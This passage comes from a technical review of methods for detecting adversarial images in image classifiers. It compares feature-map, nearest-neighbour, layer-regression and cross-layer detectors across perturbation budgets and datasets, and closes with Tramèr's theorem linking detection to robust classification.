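An attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. Lorenz and colleagues measure both with the *attack success rate under detection*, which is the attack's success rate multiplied by the detector's miss rate. On ImageNet-32 at 1/255, the attack succeeded on 99.67% of images and the feature-map detector missed 6.33% of them, so the combined rate is 0.9967 × 6.33%, or 6.3%. The image-only detector missed 49%, for a combined rate of 48.8%.

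The table gives the detection rate for the feature-map detector. Lorenz and colleagues tested the detector on CelebA-HQ, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, at several resolutions. The networks sorted the photographs into four classes by hair colour.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-32 | Faces, 32×32 | Faces, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 29.2% | 0% |
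| 2/255 | 15.1% | 4.0% | 31.9% | 7.7% |
| 1/255 | 18.8% | 6.3% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 11.8% | 17.0% | 6.3% | 29.1% |

An attacker who ignores the detector but can choose the budget does best with a small one, though not always the smallest. Of the budgets tested, the best for the attacker was 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and on the large faces, 2/255 on the small faces, and 0.5/255 on ImageNet-32. Below these budgets, the attack fails so often that being harder to detect doesn't make up for it. The 0.5/255 budget is at the limit of what an 8-bit image file can store.

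The combined rate leaves out false alarms, so it can make a detector look much better than it is. A detector that flags every image has a combined rate of zero. On a balanced test set, the false alarm rate can be calculated from the miss rate and F1. When Lorenz and colleagues used logistic regression on 128-pixel ImageNet images attacked with DeepFool, the image-only detector missed no attacks and had an F1 of 66.67, so it must also have flagged every clean image. They left the combined rate blank in that case. On ImageNet-32 at 8/255, the image-only random forest missed 11% of attacks and flagged 34% of clean images. The feature-map detector at 1/255 flagged 16% of clean images, which is far too many for most uses.

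#### Larger images

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as resolution increases. The same ℓ∞ budget allows four times the ℓ2 length at 128 pixels as at 32. At the usual budgets, their results support the conclusion. On faces at 4/255, the F1 with feature maps rose from 71 at 32 pixels to 95 at 64 and 99 at 128. (The paper has the rows for 4/255 and 8/255 swapped for the largest faces, as a comparison with another of its tables shows.)

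At small budgets, higher resolution favors the attacker. On faces at 1/255, the F1 rose only from 51 to 60 between the smallest and largest images, while the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 98%. The combined rate therefore tripled, from 13.3% to 40.5%. On ImageNet at 1/255, the F1 was 89 at 32 pixels, 90 at 64 and 81 at 128. Higher resolution makes attacks at a fixed large budget easier to detect, but it also lets attackers succeed with a smaller budget.

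### Why the smallest perturbations escape some detectors

In tests by Lorenz and colleagues, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image, and the detectors performed close to chance. With feature maps, the random forest had an F1 of 52 for DeepFool and 55 for Carlini–Wagner, and higher resolution made little difference. Metzen and colleagues detected DeepFool with 85% to 91% accuracy on ImageNet but did not test Carlini–Wagner. Harder and colleagues detected both attacks on CIFAR-10.

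The choice of features is part of the explanation. Lorenz and colleagues dropped the phases and kept only the magnitudes. In the tests by Harder and colleagues, switching from magnitudes to phases raised the AUROC for Carlini–Wagner from 0.78 to 0.93. The phases of the image itself were little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53 for every attack.

Detection also depends on which layers are used. With magnitudes, Harder and colleagues' AUROC for DeepFool was 0.62 with the image and first layer, 0.70 around the middle of the network and 0.95 with the last layers. For the basic iterative method, it was already 0.975 with the image and first layer. Combining layers from different depths gave only 0.80 for DeepFool, less than the last layers alone, so the early layers appear to have added mostly noise. Metzen and colleagues likewise found that attaching the detector later in the network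 works best for DeepFool.

The third difference is the amount of training data. Metzen and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions, and Harder and colleagues on roughly 6,400 pairs. Lorenz and colleagues used 1,500 attacked images per attack for both training and testing. In the earlier study with the same kind of detector, a single layer could supply 327,680 numbers per image. With that many numbers and few images, a classifier can easily fit accidental patterns. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues suspected that their random forests had done this on ImageNet.

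A small training set does not rule out success, however. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, trained on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images, used the same WideResNet architecture, and reported almost perfect detection of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images. Their method, multiLID, compares an image's activations at each chosen layer with those of a batch of 100 images and finds the distances d₁ to d₂₀ to the 20 nearest. An older measure, *local intrinsic dimensionality* or LID, turns these distances into one number:

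LID = −1 / (average of log(dᵢ/dₖ))

where dₖ is the largest of the distances. MultiLID instead keeps every value −log(dᵢ/dₖ) and gives them all to a random forest. With three neighbours, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.44, and so do distances of 0.5, 4 and 4. MultiLID gives 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for the first set but 2.08, 0 and 0 for the second, so it can tell them apart.

If this result holds up, the feature maps contain plenty of evidence of minimum-size attacks, but the magnitude detector discards it. Near-perfect scores against such small perturbations should be treated with caution, however. If the comparison batch includes the clean original of an attacked image, the nearest distance will be unusually small, which would reveal the attack in a test but not in real use. Results for the older LID detector have also varied widely between tests. Harder and colleagues measured an AUROC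 of 0.90 for it against PGD, while Lorenz, Harder and colleagues found F1 scores of 47 to 53 against the attacks that make up AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Any claim that an attack is undetectable, or always detectable, must therefore be limited to a specific detector, set of layers and training data.

### Signals that weaken as the budget grows

Some detectors do not improve as ε grows. Yun and colleagues' detector combines two scores. The first uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The reconstruction errors are large when an image's activations are not related across layers as they are for clean images. The second score measures how much the output changes relative to the intermediate layers when slight learned transformations are applied to the image, with extra weight for images whose predicted class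 is uncertain.

The rebuilding score and the output score were both tested on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square, at ten ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 2.6/255 to 25.5/255. The rebuilding score's AUROC generally rose with the budget. The output score's AUROC often fell, possibly because a larger attack pushes the image further past the class boundary, where slight transformations no longer change the output much. The combined score varied more smoothly than either score alone. A detector that must work across budgets may therefore need evidence from both the hidden layers and the output.

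A larger budget can cause more false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes detectors based on the classifier's margin and on limits to how fast its output can change. On MNIST, they caught every attack at all ℓ2 budgets tested, but the false positive rate rose from below 3% for budgets up to 0.2 to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet, they caught at least 98.8% of attacks at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, with false positive rates as high as about 55%. Such detectors in effect flag an image if a perturbation of size ε could have changed its predicted class, and more clean images meet that condition as ε grows.

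Kumar (2018), *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, describes a test that uses only the image. It treats each colour channel as a matrix and adds up the squares of its smallest singular values, which hold little of a clean image's content but react strongly to noise. The test flags an image if the sum lies outside the range of the middle 90% of clean images, so its false positive rate is 10%. On MNIST, it caught every attack at four ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, probably because the background of a clean digit is perfectly black and any noise stands out. On CIFAR-10, it caught about 90% of attacks at 0.01 but only about 80% at 0.3, although detection usually improves as the budget grows. The test failed at 0.0001, which Kumar expects because the change in the sum is proportional to ε², so a budget 100 times smaller makes the change 10,000 times smaller.

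### Is 8/255 too large?

Lorenz and colleagues use these results to criticize RobustBench's standard budget. They note that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner succeed as often as AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 and are much harder to detect. Even with a smaller budget, they say, AutoAttack is less effective than those two attacks when a detector is used. They fear that a benchmark with such strong attacks could hold back methods that would be useful in practice. The trial by Redgrave and Czajka also suggests that people often notice perturbations of 8/255.

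RobustBench measures robust accuracy, not how hard an attack is to detect. Robust accuracy at 8/255 covers every perturbation up to that size, including all those up to 1/255, so a classifier that passes the test also withstands the smaller attacks that a detector would miss. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that robust accuracy does not suit a method that rejects images instead of classifying them correctly.

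The budget an attacker needs also depends on the network. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only standard networks, which a perturbation of 1/255 or 2/255 is often enough to fool. RobustBench mainly ranks adversarially trained networks, and Zhang and colleagues found, using PGD, that small perturbations fool such networks much less often. An attacker may therefore have to use a budget at which detection becomes easy, so adversarial training and detection could support each other.

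The criticism applies more strongly to how researchers test detectors. At 8/255, even a detector that sees only the pixels can score above 95 on CIFAR-10, so a high score at that budget is weak evidence that a detector will work at 1/255. Many recent tests still use only budgets at which detection is easy. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), which refines a network's intermediate features to make attacks easier to detect, compares budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. For ℓ2 attacks, Yun and colleagues tested their detector only at a budget of 0.6, where the classifier got every image wrong, although 0.2 had already cut its accuracy to 6%. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector for CLIP, uses a single, smaller ℓ∞ budget of 3/255.

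## Which layers give a detector its signal

A detector receives only one version of an image, so it needs a description of clean activations to compare it with. Some detectors describe each layer separately and flag an image whose activations lie far from the clean ones. Others describe how a clean image's activations in different layers relate to one another, and flag an image whose early and late activations don't match. The second approach has given better results recently, probably because an attack changes the activations in some layers much more than in others.

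### Distance from the class averages

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a vector of activations h lies from an average μ, scaling each direction by its ordinary variation. Its square is

M = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations, which records how much each one varies and which ones vary together. Take the earlier example of clean activations with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and an attack that shifts them by 5 and 0.3. The squared Euclidean distance is 25.09, nearly all of it from the first direction. M is (5/10)² + (0.3/0.1)² = 9.25, nearly all of it from the second. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore find a small shift in a direction where clean images hardly vary.

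Lee and colleagues built an attack detector on this distance in 2018. At each layer, they calculated an average for every class and one covariance matrix for all the classes, then scored an image by its distance to the nearest class average. The covariance matrix is the weak point because a layer with 2,048 activations has about 2.1 million separate covariances to estimate. Errors matter most in the low-variance directions, because M gives those the most weight.

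*Feature paths* use a simpler distance but measure it throughout the network. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, average the activations of each class's training images after every residual block and scale each average to length 1. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between its activations and each class average at every block, then add up the similarities for each class with fixed weights. The image's score is the highest of these totals, and the detector flags the image if the score falls below a threshold.

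A clean image should stay close to one class throughout the network, whereas an attacked image changes class partway through. Suppose an attacked lemon has similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to "lemon" at three blocks, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to "tomato". The averages are 0.50 and 0.57, and its score is the higher one, 0.57. A clean lemon with similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to "lemon" scores 0.80. Sun and colleagues leave out the last blocks because every image there is so close to some class average that the similarities no longer separate clean from attacked images.

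They tested CIFAR-10 networks against Auto-PGD at 8/255 and detected 80.3% of attacked images on a ResNet-20 and 82.8% on a ResNet-18. They give no false alarm rate with these figures and set the threshold using both clean and attacked images, so the results can't be compared with an AUROC.

Their layer-by-layer measurements are more informative. When they classified attacked images by the nearest class average at a single block of the ResNet-20, blocks 2, 3 and 4 were each correct more than 35% of the time, while the network's final answer was correct only 4.9% of the time. A vote among these three blocks on the images the detector had flagged brought accuracy under attack to 44.2%, and the same blocks of the ResNet-18 brought it to 46.1%. The early and middle layers still hold much of the evidence for the original class after the output has changed.

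### Neighbours in each layer

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), whose formula appeared in the previous section, estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance from an image quadruples the number of neighbours, the dimensionality is 2, as it is for points spread over a flat sheet. An attack may push the activations off the region where clean images lie, to a place where all the neighbours are about equally far away. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.44, while neighbours at 9, 9.5 and 10 give 19. The detector calculates one LID per layer and passes the values to a small classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

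Papernot and McDaniel's *deep k-nearest neighbours*, also from 2018, uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. At each layer, it finds the k training images whose activations are nearest to those of the new image. It then counts the neighbours that don't belong to the predicted class and adds up the counts:

α(x) = Σ over layers l of (number of neighbours at layer l from other classes)

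The image's *credibility* is the share of held-out clean images with an α at least as large. Suppose a network calls an attacked lemon a tomato, and the image has ten neighbours at each of three layers. If eight neighbours are not tomatoes at the first layer, five at the second and none at the third, α is 8 + 5 + 0 = 13. If 2% of the held-out clean images have an α of 13 or more, the credibility is 0.02.

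Yun and colleagues compared both methods with the two parts of their own detector, described below. They used a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 13/255) for FGSM, 0.02 (about 5/255) for PGD, and 8/255 for the other attacks.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | ImageNet: FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
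| Deep nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| LID, trained on the attacks tested | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Rebuilding score | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Output score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The nearest-neighbour method did little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that early layers respond to colours and edges, so even a clean image has many neighbours from other classes in those layers. LID's results depended heavily on which images it was trained on. On ImageNet, its AUROC for PGD was 0.98 when it was trained on PGD images and 0.53 when it wasn't. The multiLID detector, which had near-perfect results in the previous section, is also trained on attacked images.

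### Predicting late layers from early ones

*Layer Regression* needs only clean images for training. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, proposed it, and they developed it further in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (2025). The detector works in four steps:

1. Choose a few layers before the last hidden layer, take a slice of the activations from each, and join the slices into one vector v.
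2. Train a small network m, with two hidden layers of its own, to predict the classifier's last hidden layer from v. Use clean images only.
3. For a new image, run the classifier once and compare the prediction m(v) with the actual activations of the last hidden layer.
4. Use the mean squared error as the score, and flag the image if the error is above a threshold.

The attacker keeps the pixel change small while making the output change as large as possible. The early activations therefore stay close to their clean values. If the predictor isn't too sensitive to small changes, it still predicts roughly the late features of the clean image. The actual late features have moved towards another class, so the prediction error rises.

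Suppose a late activation is normally three times an early one, and a detector predicts the late value by tripling the early value. For a clean image with an early value of 2 and a late value of 6.1, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 0.01. If an attack moves the early value to 2.1 and the late value to 8, the prediction is 6.3 and the squared error rises to 2.89. The detector can compute this error without access to the clean image.

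In 2024, Mumcu and Yilmaz presented as a theorem the claim that an attack changes the last layer's activations more than the first layer's. In 2025 they called it a conjecture, which is more accurate. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 makes the shift at the first layer 1,000 times larger without changing any output. The shifts should therefore be compared only after scaling each layer. When Mumcu and Yilmaz divided each shift by the combined length of the clean and attacked activations, the results for PGD images on a ResNet-50 agreed with the conjecture.

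#### The choice of input layers

The layer just before the target is the easiest to predict from, but the attack has already shifted it, so the prediction and the target may move together and the error may stay small. The attack barely changes the first layer, but a small network can't reproduce everything the classifier computes between its first and last layers, so the error is large even for clean images. Mumcu and Yilmaz therefore use a mixture of layers, such as the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers of a ResNet-50. The detector did worse with only early layers or only final layers. Three layers chosen at random, with the middle 60% of each, worked well.

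#### Results by attack and network

They tested six networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 against seven ℓ∞ attacks at their default settings, which let PGD change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Three networks were convolutional and three (ViT, DeiT and LeViT) were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table gives the AUROC for PGD, Auto-PGD and ANDA, a recent attack designed to transfer between networks.

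| Network | ImageNet: PGD | Auto-PGD | ANDA | CIFAR-100: PGD | Auto-PGD | ANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| DeiT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LeViT | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

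Layer Regression's AUROC against AutoAttack was between 0.96 and 0.99 on all six networks. The only other detector with similar results was EPS-AD, which is based on an image-generating diffusion model. EPS-AD took about 3 seconds per image, compared with 0.0004 seconds for Layer Regression.

Mumcu and Yilmaz also varied the budget of PGD attacks on the ViT, from 4 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale, and found the same AUROC at every setting. This is plausible for a score based on the mismatch between layers, because they tested only attacked images that the network misclassified. In all of those images, the late features must have moved to another class at any budget. A smaller budget leaves the early layers closer to their clean values, which does not necessarily reduce the mismatch.

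However, a budget of 4 is not very small for an undefended network, and the magnitude detectors in the previous section performed worst at 1 and 2. None of the seven attacks searches for the smallest successful perturbation. An attack that stops at a near-tie between two classes moves the late features only partway toward the new class, so the prediction error would probably be smaller. The test also left out clean images that the network misclassified, which are probably among the most likely to cause false alarms.

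### Rebuilding early layers from the last one

Yun and colleagues run the prediction in the opposite direction. For each layer k in a chosen range, they train a small network R_k on clean images to rebuild that layer's activations z_k from those of the last hidden layer, z_L. The error for a new image is

e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖²

If an attack has given the last hidden layer the features of a tomato, R_k should reconstruct the activations a tomato would produce at the earlier layer k, but the actual activations there may still be largely those of a lemon.

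Yun and colleagues prove a condition under which the error must rise. Suppose the length of the rebuilding error for a clean image is at most 0.5. If an attack shifts layer k by 3 and the rebuilt version by only 1, the length of the new error is at least 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The same bound holds if the two shifts are swapped. The attack can avoid a larger error only if layer k and its rebuilt version shift by similar amounts in similar directions, as they do between two clean images of different classes.

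#### Combining the errors

The *rebuilding score* depends on the size of the errors and on how unevenly they fall across layers. Yun and colleagues apply a softmax to the m errors and calculate the entropy H of the result. Entropy is highest, at log m, when all the errors are equal. The score is

(log m − H) × log(average error)

Four errors of 2 give a score of 0 because the first factor is zero. Errors of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average but give a score of 0.78. If the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so an uneven pattern lowers the score instead.

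The first factor, which is based on the idea that attacks cause a few large shifts, contributes little. Removing it lowered the average AUROC over five attacks on CIFAR-10 by 1 percentage point, while removing the average error lowered it by 10 points. Most of the signal therefore comes from the total mismatch between layers rather than its concentration in a few of them.

The *output score* tests whether the prediction is stable. Yun and colleagues learn up to six slight transformations of the image, each of which starts as no change at all. Training adjusts them so that, on clean images, they disturb the hidden layers but leave the output nearly the same. For each transformation, the score is

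log(H_out × change in output) − log(change in hidden layers)

where H_out is the entropy of the class probabilities, and the detector averages the result over all the transformations. The score needs information from both ends of the network. Against AutoAttack, its AUROC was 0.996, but it fell to 0.57 without the entropy and to 0.50 without the change in the hidden layers.

To combine the two scores, the detector finds each one's percentile among clean images, converts it to the corresponding z-score on a normal curve, squares the two values and adds them. Scores at the 97.7th and 2.3rd percentiles become 2 and −2, so each adds 4 to the total. The detector therefore flags images whose layers agree unusually well as well as those whose layers agree badly.

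#### Results for the combined score

The combined AUROC on CIFAR-10 was above 0.99 for FGSM and AutoAttack and 0.96 for Square. On ImageNet it was 0.98 for FGSM, above 0.99 for PGD and 0.91 for the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The output score alone did better against Square and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so combining the scores makes detection worse for some attacks.

Another of their tests gives the detection rates at fixed false alarm rates, with every attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

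| Attack | Caught with 5% false alarms | Caught with 10% | Caught with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 90.5% | 96.5% | 99.97% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 89.9% | 93.9% |
| FGSM | 84.8% | 94.1% | 99.9% |

The AutoAttack row is inconsistent with the AUROC of 0.9999 reported for the same attack, budget and network. In that row, the detector misses 6% of attacks even when it flags half of all clean images, which limits its AUROC to about 0.97. The two results must come from different versions of the detector or the test, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

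Random noise is a useful control because a detector that reacted to any small disturbance would have little value. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean images, the detector flagged 4.5% of images with harmless random noise of 8/255. Larger changes caused more false alarms, and the detector flagged 35% of images with stronger Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated images. Resetting the threshold on images with the same kind of damage brought both rates back to about 5%, but Yun and colleagues don't report how many attacks the detector then caught. A mismatch between layers may therefore indicate an unfamiliar image as well as an attacked one.

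### Graphs of the whole network, and a detector without activations

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) represents each pass through the classifier as a graph. Each convolutional channel is a node, described by its average activation, length and share of zeros, and the connections between nodes carry the classifier's learned weights. The method keeps only nodes whose activation passes a threshold, so different images produce different graphs. A second network, trained on graphs from clean and attacked images, combines information from connected nodes and averages over the whole graph.

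On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, this detector's AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.9998 for six attacks. When the detector was trained only on white-box attacks, its AUROC on black-box attacks was at least 0.997, although the percentages in that test suggest that there were only about 30 clean and 30 attacked images per attack. The perturbation budget is a larger problem because it went up to ℓ∞ 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Many attacks on CIFAR-10 can be detected from the pixels alone even at 8/255, so high scores at 0.3 are weak evidence for the value of the graph.

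*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't use activations. It makes thousands of slight random changes to the classifier's weights, one after another, and records how the loss on each image responds. It uses the classifier's own prediction as the label, so it doesn't need the test image's true label. If two images rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector averages the correlation between the test image's losses and those of the trusted images in each class, and flags the test image if the highest class average is low.

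For example, suppose three versions of the weights give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted image. Losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on a test image would have a correlation of 1 with those losses, while losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 would have a correlation of −0.5.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a network, and they call their evidence on adversarial images preliminary. When they mapped images by these correlations for a CIFAR-10 network, clean images and images under a targeted PGD attack formed separate groups within each class. The method doesn't require choosing a layer, but it needs many more passes through the network than a detector that reads activations once.

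### A signal that disappeared after adversarial training

All the main results so far come from standard networks. In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared a standard image classifier with an adversarially trained one, using detectors it had developed to notice when a language model switches to an unusual way of answering. At each layer, the group measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average of trusted images. The AUROC for detecting adversarial images was around 0.8 in the standard classifier, depending on the layer, but the detector did no better than chance in the adversarially trained one.

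This fits the activation measurements in earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues found that PGD at 1/255 changed the last convolutional layer's outputs, relative to their clean values, about ten times as much in a standard network as in an adversarially trained one. Cianfarani and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks gave clean and attacked images similar representations at every layer. Training that shrinks the internal shift may therefore remove the evidence that a detector uses. Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries leads to the same expectation.

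A null result for one distance on one network is still weak evidence. EleutherAI describes the experiment in a single paragraph that doesn't name the attack, give its budget, or specify whether the attacked images had to fool the classifier. This last detail matters because many attacks on adversarially trained networks fail. If 60% of the attacked images had failed and the detector couldn't distinguish them from clean ones, an AUROC of 0.8 on the rest would give an overall AUROC of only 0.62.

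Some trace of an attack may also survive adversarial training. EleutherAI tried a second kind of score, based on estimates of how much the output would change if parts of a layer's activations were replaced with their averages. In the adversarially trained classifier, this score did slightly better than chance at most layers. Yun and colleagues flagged between 64% and 73% of attacks on three adversarially trained networks, even though the attacker knew about the detector, but they don't give the false alarm rate for that test.

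Adversarial training could help a detector by forcing attackers to use larger budgets, as the previous section suggested. EleutherAI's result suggests it could also make detection harder, because the larger perturbation may still cause a smaller shift inside the network. Measuring AUROC on adversarially trained and normally trained networks, each attacked with the smallest budget that reaches the same success rate, could settle which effect is stronger.

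### Early, middle or late layers

Only some of these studies can show which layer is best, because several used a fixed set of layers without trying others.

| Study | Comparison of layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | One attachment point at a time | Middle layer for FGSM and iterative attacks, later layer for DeepFool |
| Harder and colleagues | Groups of layers from early to late | Image and first layer enough for the basic iterative method, last layers best for DeepFool |
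| EleutherAI | One layer at a time | AUROC depends on the layer in a standard network |
| Mumcu and Yilmaz | Several selections of input layers | A mixture beats only early or only final layers |
| Yun and colleagues | Different starting points for the range of layers | Little difference on average |
| Sun and colleagues | Accuracy at each block, not detection | Blocks 2 to 4 keep much of the original class |
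| Ben Hmida and Khan | None | All layers together |

Detectors that read layers separately disagree about which layers give the best signal, and much of this disagreement is explained by the choice of attack. An iterative attack that uses its full budget can be detected at almost any layer, including the first. DeepFool's perturbation is much smaller, so it may be detectable only after the network has amplified it. The feature counts from Gorton and Lewis suggest a different pattern for FGSM, which changed the number of active features most in the early layers and hardly at all in the last.

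The exact choice of layers matters less for detectors that compare layers. Yun and colleagues divided ResNet-110 into 56 blocks and started both scores at block 1, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The average AUROC was 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than with the best separate starting block for each score. Detection of PGD was the most sensitive to this choice, losing 3.5 points when both scores started at block 1 and 1.3 when they started at block 30. Including the earliest layers therefore made detection slightly worse.

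Vision transformers also seem to give a usable signal, but a less consistent one. Averaged over all seven attacks, Layer Regression's AUROC on ImageNet was 0.99 for the three transformers and 0.97 for the three convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.95 for the transformers and 0.99 for the convolutional networks. Yun and colleagues adapted their detector to a ViT with twelve blocks, using the last block to rebuild the others. At a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, its AUROC for PGD was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for LID. LID did better for FGSM on CIFAR-100, with 0.91 against 0.88. Both cross-layer detectors combine activations from several depths of the transformer, so we can't tell from these scores whether its early, middle or late blocks carry most of the signal.

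## Detection when the attacker knows about the detector

Nearly every detection rate so far comes from fixed attacks. Testing against a fixed attack covers only the perturbations that attack returns. The same norm bound usually allows many others that are about as strong, and an attacker who knows about the detector can search for one it accepts.

In the two-input example from the section on attacks, the classifier's margin is 1, and it falls by 3 for each unit subtracted from the first input and by 4 for each unit added to the second. Suppose the second input hardly varies among clean images, so a detector flags any image in which it is more than 0.1 above its usual value. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings the margin to 0, (−0.12, 0.16), triggers the detector. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.05) avoids detection and still lowers the margin to −0.1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15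 could fool the classifier alone, but would need a larger budget, such as 0.3, to fool the detector as well.

Fixed attacks often become easier to detect as the perturbation budget ε grows, but an attacker who knows about the detector can never do worse with a larger ε, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every perturbation up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2 equally well, although running that classifier would take an infeasible amount of computation. A defense that can refuse to answer when it detects an attack can therefore withstand perturbations at most twice as large as one that must classify the attacked image correctly.

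The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system f, which returns either a class or ⊥, meaning that it rejects the image. It uses three error rates:

- The *risk* is the share of clean images for which f does not return the correct class y. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error.
- The *robust risk* at ε applies to a classifier that can't reject. It is the share of images for which at least one permitted perturbation leads to a wrong class.
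- The *robust risk with detection* at ε is the share of images for which f gets the clean image wrong, or accepts at least one permitted perturbation and gives it a wrong class.

With d for the distance between two images, the last two are

R_adv(ε) = E[max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y}]

R_det(ε) = E[max 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}}]

where the maximum is over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not, and E is the average over images. Suppose that out of 100 clean images a system misclassifies 5 and rejects another 5, and that an attacker can get a wrong answer past the detector on 10 of the rest. The risk is 10% and the robust risk with detection is 20%, so the robust accuracy with detection is 80%.

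Now take a system with a risk of α and a robust risk with detection of β at ε. Tramèr builds a classifier from it that handles any image x̂ in two steps:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's class. If there is none, guess.

On clean images, this classifier copies every answer the system gives, so its risk is at most α. For attacked images, let x be a clean image on which the system is robust up to ε, and let x̂ be an attacked version within ε/2 of it. If the system accepts x̂, the class is correct, because x̂ is well within ε. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

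d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

and the system gives the correct class to every image it accepts within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore correct on every such x̂, and its robust risk at ε/2 is at most β.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, if an attacker raises a pixel from its clean value of 100 to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108. These include the original value and are all within 8 levels of it. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

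The difficulty is the number of images to search. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image saved at 8 bits can take nine levels within 4/255, which makes about 10^2,931 images. Gradient methods could speed up the search, but they aren't guaranteed to find an accepted image.

### From a classifier back to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of β at ε/2 can be turned into a system with a robust risk with detection of at most β at ε. The system runs the classifier on the input x̂ and rejects x̂ if the classifier assigns a different class to any other image within ε/2 of it.

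Suppose the classifier is robust at x, and the system accepts an attacked image x̂ at most ε away from x. Because the system accepts x̂, every image within ε/2 of x̂ has the same class as x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it has the class of x̂ and also the correct class of x. These classes must therefore be the same, which means the accepted answer is correct.

In this direction, the system rejects a clean image whenever a differently classified image lies within ε/2, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For example, a classifier with 96% accuracy on clean images and 75% under attacks of up to 8/255 would become a detector for attacks of up to 16/255 that correctly classifies only 75% of clean images.

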